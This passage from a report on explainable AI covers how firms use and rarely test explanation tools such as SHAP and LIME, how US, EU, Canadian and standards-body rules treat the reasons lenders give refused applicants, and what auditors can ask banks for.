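Some of these organisations did apply formal criteria. Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses with the criterion for each. The team behind a smile detector measured faithfulness, and a team working on cash distribution measured how much explanations changed when the input changed slightly. For three other uses, in lending, insurance and the detection of malicious reviews, the criterion was completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output. SHAP has this property by design, so the check can catch a faulty calculation but cannot show that the scores describe the model well.

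One firm in the study explained credit models for banks. Before a model went live, risk analysts reviewed its SHAP explanations to check that it used the features a person would. The firm had also tried LIME and found that its explanations did not match human intuition. Some of LIME's odd results probably came from its random sampling, as later research suggested. But intuition is a poor way to choose between tools, because an explanation can seem plausible without being accurate.

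In other industries there is little to test. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) reports interviews with engineers who build news recommendation systems. None of the organisations explicitly said that it used explanation algorithms. Three had internal dashboards. When recommendations went wrong, some engineers picked a few users and looked at what those users and similar ones had read. One participant thought the team's engineers "probably use everything", but did not know.

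### The lack of an agreed test

Practitioners often attribute limited testing to a lack of established ways to evaluate explanations. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience explaining language systems, about two-thirds of them from industry. The interviewees complained that there were no agreed metrics, no benchmarks for comparing methods and few datasets with known right answers. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

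A study at the lorry maker Daimler Truck shows how the difficulty arises before anyone builds anything. For *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners to write requirements for explanations in a real driver-assistance system. Engineers normally write requirements for properties such as braking distance or reaction time, with a number that the product must meet. The participants disagreed about what an explanation was, and in brainstorming sessions they drifted towards performance and safety, which they knew how to measure. They could not turn their wishes for explanations into testable statements, and when they validated the requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help its user. The results are preliminary and come from one company, but they fit what the interviewees in other industries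 said.

Some tests need no agreed standard, so the lack of one does not explain why people skip them. A bank can run its explanation tool on a model with random weights, or compare the tool's top reason with one picked at random. It can also set its own passing score, as it does for the accuracy of its loan model. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that these metrics matter for real work. That is plausible, since computed scores have so far predicted human performance badly. But it is an inference, because the survey did not ask people who used no metric why they hadn't.

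### Cost, delay and ready-made software

Time pressure is one documented reason companies limit their testing. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine researchers and practitioners, five of them research scientists at large technology companies. The industry participants said they almost always have another AI model judge open-ended text, because they need results quickly and human annotation is often infeasible outside long projects. One participant described looking at a sample of the outputs, which was "not very satisfactory". Another, a professor, has people annotate a small part of the data and compares their judgments with the automated scores. A company could do the same and would at least learn how often its automated judge is wrong. Three of the nine participants had not evaluated explanations directly and spoke from similar work, such as judging summaries.

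Computation adds to the delay. Ten of the 34 survey respondents had trouble finding the computing resources or data that a method required. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees said that explanations could take too long for systems that must answer in real time, and that the usual methods become infeasible on very large language models. A test that needs thousands of explanations is even harder to run when each one is slow to produce.

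For a model the size of the bank's, cost is a good reason to run few studies with professionals, but it doesn't justify skipping tests altogether. Explaining a randomised copy of a small credit model would take an engineer an afternoon at most. Cost also doesn't explain why people who do run a check so often choose one that measures plausibility, since paying experts to review explanations costs more than deleting a feature and running the model again.

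The popularity of ready-made software is well documented, but how it affects testing is a guess. Everyone Dhaini and colleagues interviewed had used SHAP, LIME or both. In the survey, only four people had failed to find an easy implementation, while eight had not known which method to choose and nine had been unsure how to set its parameters. Tools seem to be easier to get than advice on choosing and using them. SHAP will produce a tidy chart for almost any model, including one with random weights, so a team under pressure can finish its explanation task without seeing any reason to test the result.

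Software developers could test whether convenience matters by giving half of their users a version that also explains a randomised copy of the model automatically and shows the two charts side by side. They could then compare how often each group rejects the tool or investigates further. If the groups behaved alike, convenience would be a weaker explanation than it seems.

### Explanations wanted for reassurance

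Many organisations want explanations because they make people more comfortable with AI. A data scientist at a consultancy told Dhaini and colleagues that the aim was to remove obstacles to adopting AI and "reassure the clients". Of the 34 survey respondents, 20 named greater trust as a goal, the same number that named understanding patterns in data. One research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and in some organisations it had become a checklist item.

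This motive seems to weaken testing, although that is an inference. If a vendor needs a bank's managers to feel confident, a chart that looks sensible is enough, and a faithfulness test can only cost the vendor money or lose the sale. Testing whether an explanation raises trust would not protect the bank either, because an empty explanation can raise trust, as in Eiband and colleagues' study.

The same interviews also suggest that some practitioners care whether explanations are accurate. When Dhaini and colleagues asked what makes an explanation useful, faithfulness to the model was one of the most common answers. Eighteen of the 34 survey respondents wanted to debug or improve a model, and an explanation that only reassures them is useless for that. Only three mentioned compliance with regulations. People can want accurate explanations and still stop testing once everyone in the meeting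 is satisfied, because nothing in the project requires them to continue.

### Access to users and confidential models

University researchers rarely have access to loan officers, fraud analysts or surgeons, which partly explains why so few of their studies involve experts. The problem also occurs outside research on explanations. After the team behind the 0.7% figure presented its results, a disability studies researcher told them that developers often test tools for blind people on sighted people wearing blindfolds, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

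This cause applies much less to a company that wants to test a tool on its own staff. The bank employs the loan officers, owns the files and runs the model. Freeing up the officers' time may be expensive, but the bank doesn't have to find them. Refused applicants are harder to reach because a lender has no continuing relationship with them. In the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied, end users mostly never saw the explanations, and a company can hardly test how well applicants understand an explanation it doesn't intend to show them.

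Confidentiality is one reason companies don't show explanations to outsiders. Three organisations raised concerns about data privacy with Bhatt and colleagues, because an explanation can reveal something about the training data or help a competitor copy the model. Practitioners at Daimler Truck also found that transparency conflicted with confidentiality when they checked their requirements against the law. Neither concern prevents a company from testing explanations internally, because its engineers can already see the model and the data.

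Confidentiality does keep outsiders from testing. A university team cannot check the reasons a bank gives for its refusals without the model or at least a large number of decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues could study professional fraud analysts only because they had a retailer's real orders and risk scores. Companies also probably test more than they publish, but outsiders cannot tell how much more. A bank may have run an excellent test last year without publishing the report, and several of the organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews took part only on condition of anonymity.

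### What reviewers reward

Researchers advance by publishing. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers and found that 77% proposed a new method, while about 17% proposed a new way to evaluate explanations. They want conference reviewers to treat a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in itself, not merely as support for a method. Suh and colleagues likewise ask reviewers to challenge papers that claim explainability with little evidence.

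Both groups infer that reviewers favour new methods, but neither measured it. The same 77% would result if researchers preferred inventing methods to testing them and reviewers accepted both kinds of paper equally often. A conference could check this by comparing acceptance rates for the two kinds of paper. Any preference among reviewers would affect companies indirectly, because engineers choose from the methods that published research has made popular, along with whatever testing those methods have had.

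Some researchers also avoid user studies on principle, and Nauta and colleagues collect their arguments. Participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises methods that accurately show what the network does. Crowdsourcing platforms often pay badly, and other teams can seldom repeat the results. The first argument is right that people's opinions can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to the network. But it isn't a reason to leave people out when a paper claims that its method helps them. A study can avoid much of the problem by counting correct decisions instead of asking participants which explanation they like.

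### The companies' case

Engineers who use explanations for debugging have a good reply to demands for more testing, which is that they can act on a tool's hint and see whether the model improves, without knowing in advance whether the tool is faithful. At one of the companies in Bhatt and colleagues' study, heat maps showed that a program meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, since people who smile usually raise their cheeks too. An engineer can then collect faces with raised cheeks and no smile, retrain the program and count its errors to check whether the hint was right. If the heat map was misleading, the engineer has lost a few days.

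The argument holds only when somebody acts on a hint from the tool. When the tool misses a fault, the engineer makes no repair and gets no feedback about the miss. In Kaur and colleagues' exercise, the data scientists missed most of the planted faults, and nothing in their normal work would have corrected them until the model made serious mistakes.

A successful repair doesn't show that the tool was needed, because the engineer might have found the same fault by reading the model's 50 worst errors. For a few months, a company could log whether somebody acted on each of the tool's hints, how long that took, and whether errors on new data fell. It could then have some engineers spend the same number of hours reading errors without the tool. The log would take a few minutes per hint, and the comparison would show whether the tool saves time, which is what a debugging team wants to know.

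Companies can also point out that their staff find explanations useful. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of 34 people said the methods had helped at least moderately, and only one said they had not helped at all. Yet 15 of the 34 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, so at least seven people reported a benefit from explanations whose quality they did not know how to check. They may be right about the benefit, but people in Kim and colleagues' document-matching experiment were often wrong about such benefits.

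Eleven of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said that the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. This is less favourable than the survey's result but doesn't contradict it, because a tool can help somewhat and still fall short of what its users need. The interviewees may also have had worse tools, because they all worked with language, where explanations are harder to test and compute than for a table of loan data.

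The debugging argument is weakest when the explanation is for people outside the engineering team. Half of the 34 survey respondents had intended their explanations for experts in other fields, and 10 for people with no relevant expertise. An applicant who is refused a loan cannot retrain the model to check whether missed payments were the reason. A company that accepts rough hints for debugging therefore needs a separate test before it puts the same output in a letter to an applicant, even if its engineers have used the tool successfully for years.

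### Companies that did test

Some companies have tested explanation methods thoroughly and published disappointing results. Google DeepMind tested its SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues at Anthropic tested tools that read a model's internal activity, and researchers at Microsoft tested the readable formula for apartment prices. Some of the critics also work in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues include employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Bosch and eBay.

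A simpler example comes from an insurer in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews. It wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced the price of their policy, and tried a method that traces a prediction back to the training data. The calculation was too slow to use. When the insurer let it run anyway, it found that many of the influential drivers were unusual ones who affected every customer's price. An explanation that is nearly the same for every customer does little to explain any one customer's price, and the insurer did not adopt the method. It found the problem by comparing different customers' explanations, which required neither an agreed metric nor a large budget.

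These cases show that companies can do this work and survive publishing a negative result, but they are less informative about the typical lender. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft have large research groups whose members build their reputations by publishing, and most of their studies tested a method in general, not a product the company was about to sell. A vendor whose only product is an explanation tool has much more to lose from a negative result. Zest AI published an experiment supporting its own explanations, and it is reasonable to suspect that a vendor would be slower to publish an unfavorable one, though there is no direct evidence of suppressed results.

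### Harm from untested explanations

The clearest official finding about untested explanations comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a United States regulator. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports on examinations of institutions that use credit scoring models. According to Compliance Cohort's *CFPB Releases Winter 2025 Edition of Supervisory Highlights*, examiners found that car lenders using machine-learning scores often failed to ensure that their refusal notices gave the right reasons, and had not validated the process for selecting those reasons. Financial Services Perspectives' *CFPB Examinations Highlight Fair Lending Risks in Credit Scoring Models* (2025) adds that the examiners told institutions to test their methods for identifying the principal reasons.

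This is good evidence that lenders sent out reasons they had not checked, but it doesn't show that a particular applicant received a false reason and lost money or an opportunity because of it. The closest case in research is the misreading of Shapley values in the clinical-trials study that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise, but a mistake in a paper doesn't show that a patient was harmed.

The lack of documented harm is weak evidence that untested explanations are safe, because such harm would be hard to see even if it were common. Suppose the bank's letter gives debt as the reason for a refusal when the real cause was a recent job change. The applicant spends a year paying off debt, applies again and is refused again. The applicant cannot tell whether the first letter was wrong or something else has changed since, and the bank's records show only two refusals, each with a reason. Moshkovitz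 and colleagues did not ask about harm in their survey, and practitioners who had never tested an explanation could not have answered anyway.

A lender could look for this harm in files it already has. It could find people who were refused, corrected the problem given in their refusal letter, and applied again, then count how many the model approved. Their other circumstances will have changed too, so the lender should also rerun each original application with only the stated problem corrected. If the model would still have refused most of them, many people followed their letter and fixed something that could not have got them the loan by itself.

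## What laws and technical standards require

The rules on explaining AI decisions range from binding duties towards refused applicants to voluntary technical standards. A lender that sends applicants unchecked reasons may be breaking the law, but none of the main rules specifies how to check an explanation or sets a test it has to pass.

### Notices to refused applicants in the United States

Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and Regulation B sets out the details. Lenders must also give reasons for some unfavourable changes to existing credit. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) names the Fair Credit Reporting Act as a second source of such duties, which also cover people offered higher rates.

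The official interpretation of Regulation B comes closest to a standard of accuracy. The reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues read this as requiring faithfulness. The interpretation does not prescribe a method for finding the principal reasons, but it gives two examples. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls.

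Both examples suit a traditional scorecard, where each factor adds its own points. They are harder to apply to a model in which the effect of debt depends on how long the applicant has had a job. The CFPB had issued circulars confirming that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms, but it withdrew them in 2025 along with other guidance. A 2026 rule then removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its results. Neither change affected that duty or the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race.

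### How one bank's researchers choose the reasons

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues use it as a case study. It has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that make sense to an applicant. For example, several measures of credit history become one factor.
2. Choose a reference profile, which describes an applicant whom the model would approve.
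3. Divide the difference in predicted risk between the reference profile and the applicant among the factors, as SHAP does.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares in the letter.

The procedure measures risk in log-odds, which for a probability of default p is ln(p / (1 − p)).

The researchers presented this as a way to choose reasons, not as a test, but it implies a view of what makes one letter better than another. Shanklin and colleagues worked out an evaluation that ranks letters of equal length in exactly the same order. It replaces a group D of the applicant's factors with the reference values, records how far the risk score s falls, and repeats this for other groups:

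Score of a letter = correlation between [s(x) − s(x with D replaced)] and [share of the letter's reasons that are in D]

A letter scores well if replacing more of its stated reasons tends to produce a larger fall. The procedure always picks the letter with the highest score, so it would always pass this evaluation, and a bank can't use the evaluation to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues then examine whether the legal setting justifies two of the choices, starting with the reference profile. An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose an applicant has a five-year credit history and two missed payments. In the bank's model, the log-odds rise by 0.1 for each year the history is shorter than the reference and by 0.6 for each missed payment.

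| Reference profile | Effect of short history | Effect of missed payments | First reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant (20 years, none missed) | 1.5 | 1.2 | Short history |
| Barely approved applicant (6 years, none missed) | 0.1 | 1.2 | Missed payments |

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The letter explains why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving them, and applicants need to know where they fell short. The first example in the official interpretation also uses people who only just passed. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its example uses a strong profile, with every feature set at a favourable 75th percentile. The argument is persuasive about what helps applicants but weaker as a reading of the law, because the second official example uses the average of all applicants.

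The law gives much less guidance on the other choice, which is how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency (falling behind on payments) adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
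|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. It scores 0.69 on the implied evaluation, while a letter naming the other two factors scores 0.43. If the applicant needs a fall of 3.5 to qualify, correcting the credit-use figure would be enough, but correcting the delinquency would not. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

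Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If the model adds a penalty of 4 when either factor is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one leaves the whole penalty in place. Each factor then appears to have no effect, so the letter might mention neither.

Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason but does not define how to divide a joint effect, so it does not settle which ranking is right. Dividing the effect among the factors avoids counting it twice, but naming every factor that could have changed the result better serves the aim of helping applicants correct errors. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open and do not examine whether correlation is the right way to combine the results. In the meantime, a bank could keep its procedure and add a check for any unnamed factor that would reverse the refusal if it alone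 were changed.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A company that provides such a system must make it transparent enough for lenders to interpret and use its output properly. If a person affected by a decision asks for an explanation, the lender must give a clear and meaningful one that covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

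This right to an explanation covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Both duties are binding law, but the Act does not specify how to test whether an explanation is faithful or whether the person understood it. A lender could describe the main elements of a decision in general terms, and the applicant would struggle to show that the description was wrong.

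The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when most duties for high-risk systems would take effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on providers and users of systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from these duties, but it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, which the proposal did cover. A lender therefore has to check the amended Act for the dates when the duties and the right each take effect.

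### Bank rules on model risk

Bank supervisors also have rules on model risk, which is the risk of losses from relying on a faulty or misused model. These rules mainly concern explanations given inside the bank, by the people who build a model to the managers and independent reviewers who have to challenge it.

The three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), reviewers assess whether a model's design is sound. Where the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. The guidance does not define those measures or set a passing score. It is not binding, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. It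 applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents.

On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its more explicit handbook on the subject through a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), the handbook had called for a decision on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so further guidance may follow.

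A later framework from the OCC (2026) helps examiners assess the generative systems and agents that the April guidance excludes, including those that make credit decisions. It suggests stronger controls and more independent validation where a failure would do more harm. Its 16 components include testing, documentation and transparency, but none is specifically for explanations. The framework offers considerations for examiners' judgement rather than requirements.

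Canada's federal financial regulator, OSFI, is making its expectations more explicit. Its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to banks and insurers. Under the guideline, institutions should set explainability requirements when they develop a model, and these may vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. They should also consider other controls for black-box models. OSFI added material on explainability after institutions asked for more guidance. Each institution still decides how much explanation is enough, so two banks could set very different standards for the same kind of loan model.

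### Scaling the requirements to the risk

In a paper for the Basel-based Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list limits of current explanation techniques, including inaccuracy, instability and the lack of a universally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete.

Existing rules on model risk make these limits matter more. A bank must examine a model more closely if it rates the model as risky, and it must rate a model as riskier if the model is hard to explain. The strictest explanation requirements therefore apply to the models that are hardest to explain. Third-party models add another difficulty. In a 2024 UK survey that the paper cites, half of the financial firms only partly understood the AI they used because of such models.

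Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose requiring more explanation the more critical the use and the more complex the model. A model that refuses loans would face a higher standard than a tool that helps staff find documents. Banks might need several explanation techniques for a complex model, and developers would have to justify choosing it over a simpler one. The justification requirement resembles the weaker version of Rudin's proposal, in which companies would report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

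The most controversial part of the proposal would let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler models. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight, and automatic shutdown in extreme conditions. When banks use such models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict the models to certain kinds of exposure or impose stricter minimum results. The argument for these waivers is that a ban would prevent banks from using models that manage risk better.

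Scaling the effort to the risk makes sense, but the waiver requires a supervisor to judge that a model's explanations fall only slightly short. The paper suggests that nobody can measure this reliably, and there is no accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct. The proposed safeguards mostly check the model's outputs. They could limit a bank's losses, but a refused applicant could still receive a false reason even when the model is stable and accurate.

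Other supervisors have considered requiring explanation tools. The paper describes 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, under which insurers could deploy complex systems only with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits. One sample customer explanation attributes 40% of a premium to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location. An insurer could install the software and produce this explanation without checking the percentages.

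### Voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles for explainable AI in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, its audience should be able to understand these explanations, the explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. NIST treats the accuracy of an explanation separately from the accuracy of the decision, and noted that researchers were still developing metrics for the accuracy of explanations. An explanation that people find convincing would not meet the principles if it misrepresented how the system reached its output.

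In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, a technical specification also known as TS 6254. It describes explanation methods and guides people in choosing among them. Its intended readers include developers, auditors, regulators and the people a decision affects. A clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations takes up about two of its roughly 65 pages. An annex covers concerns such as confirmation bias, excessive persuasion and information overload. The document costs 204 Swiss francs.

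The definitions in a March 2025 ISO/IEC draft could affect how companies test explanations. The draft defined "behavioural accuracy" as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions, which is close to counterfactual simulatability. But it also allowed an explanation to express either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which adequately supports the decision whether or not it influenced it. Under that definition, a sound argument for refusing a loan would count as an explanation even if the model had relied on something else. A US lender that gave such an argument in its refusal letter could violate Regulation B.

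The instruments differ most in who receives the explanation and whether anyone can enforce it:

| Instrument | Who explains what to whom | Binding? | Test of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Lender gives a refused applicant the principal reasons | Yes | None, but two examples of how to choose reasons |
| EU AI Act | Provider helps the lender interpret the output; lender explains the decision to the affected person | Yes, once the duties apply | None |
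| US model-risk guidance | Developers explain the model's design and limits to the bank's reviewers | No | None; interpretability measures are one option |
| Canada's E-23 | Institution sets the level of explanation for each use | Supervisory expectation from May 2027 | None |
| NIST principles | System gives its audience accurate, understandable reasons | No | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Depends on the audience and its objective | No | Guidance on evaluation |

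### Whether the law should require a test

Supporters of a mandatory test can point to the freedom an open duty leaves companies. In the example of the two reference profiles, the bank could change the first reason from "missed payments" to "short history" just by choosing a stronger profile. Both calculations are correct, and the applicant never sees the choice. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work for the argument that this ambiguity lets companies select explanations that are hard to contest.

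This freedom also undermines one purpose of the notices. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to give their reasons, but this works only if the reasons are true. A lender that had used a protected characteristic could look for an explanation method that names something harmless. Even honest lenders might not test their reasons unless specifically required to, as CFPB examiners found when they looked at car lenders.

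The main argument against a mandatory metric is that companies would optimise for it. A vendor could train its tool on any score a regulator chose, as Møller and colleagues did with insertion curves. Even without anyone trying to cheat, the Wells Fargo procedure gets the best possible result on the evaluation it implies. If regulators adopted that evaluation, the procedure would pass even when the letter omits the one correction that would have secured the loan.

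A single metric would also serve some users better than others, because an applicant looking for an error in their file needs different information from an investigator looking for discrimination. And some published metrics have turned out to be faulty. If a law had adopted the word-removal test that favoured random scores, regulators might have taken years to replace it.

These are good reasons to keep particular metrics out of the law, but they are not objections to requiring lenders to test their explanations. A regulator could require each lender to state what it is claiming when it gives reasons, choose a test that suits the claim, set the passing score in advance, and file the results. This would build on a recommendation from Shanklin and colleagues that evaluators report and justify the choices behind a test.

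A lender could still pick a convenient test, just as it can now pick a convenient explanation. Examiners could make this harder by rerunning a sample of refusals with a different reference profile and with altered applications the lender had not seen. The cost would fall more heavily on small lenders, though a vendor could develop one test for all its customers. Each lender would still need results for its own applicants, because a method that works well for one group of borrowers may fail for another.

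### What an auditor can ask for now

Auditors and examiners can act without a new law. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Regulation B's duty of accuracy is a firmer basis for an auditor than the guidance on model risk, because an adverse action letter that omits a principal reason violates the regulation whatever method produced it. An auditor can also ask to see the lender's validation of a particular explanation technique in the context where the lender uses it, a practice FinRegLab describes.

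For the bank's refusal letters, an auditor could make these requests:

1. **The path from model to letter.** The bank should provide the model version, the approval threshold, any human overrides, and the table that turns factors into printed reasons. If the model scores a factor that has no printed reason, that factor can never appear in a letter, however much it matters.
2. **The reference profile.** The bank should explain who chose it and why. It should then recalculate the reasons using applicants who only just qualified, and report how often the first reason changes.
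3. **Unnamed factors.** For 200 refusals, the bank should change each unnamed factor to its reference value, one at a time, and list every case where this alone would have led to approval. With 12 unnamed factors, this takes 2,400 runs, which is very little work for a small credit model.
4. **The vendor's evidence.** A vendor's own report is not enough if it tested the tool on different borrowers. The bank should have results from its own applications.
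5. **Failures.** The bank should show which explanations failed its tests and what it changed as a result. A record with no failures may mean that the tests were too easy.

A case on the third list is not automatically a violation, because the law does not define a principal reason as one that would have reversed the decision. But the bank should be able to explain why it left that factor out. If many cases involve the same factor, the auditor has good reason to question the whole procedure.

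An EU auditor could ask the provider how it tested the explanation tool, then ask the lender for a sample of the explanations it gave customers. If a language model helped make the decision, the auditor should rerun the case several times with the stated reason removed, rather than rely on the model's written reasons.

All of this requires access to the model. An auditor who receives only the letters can check their wording but not whether the reasons are true, so the auditor should first ask for permission to run the model on altered applications.
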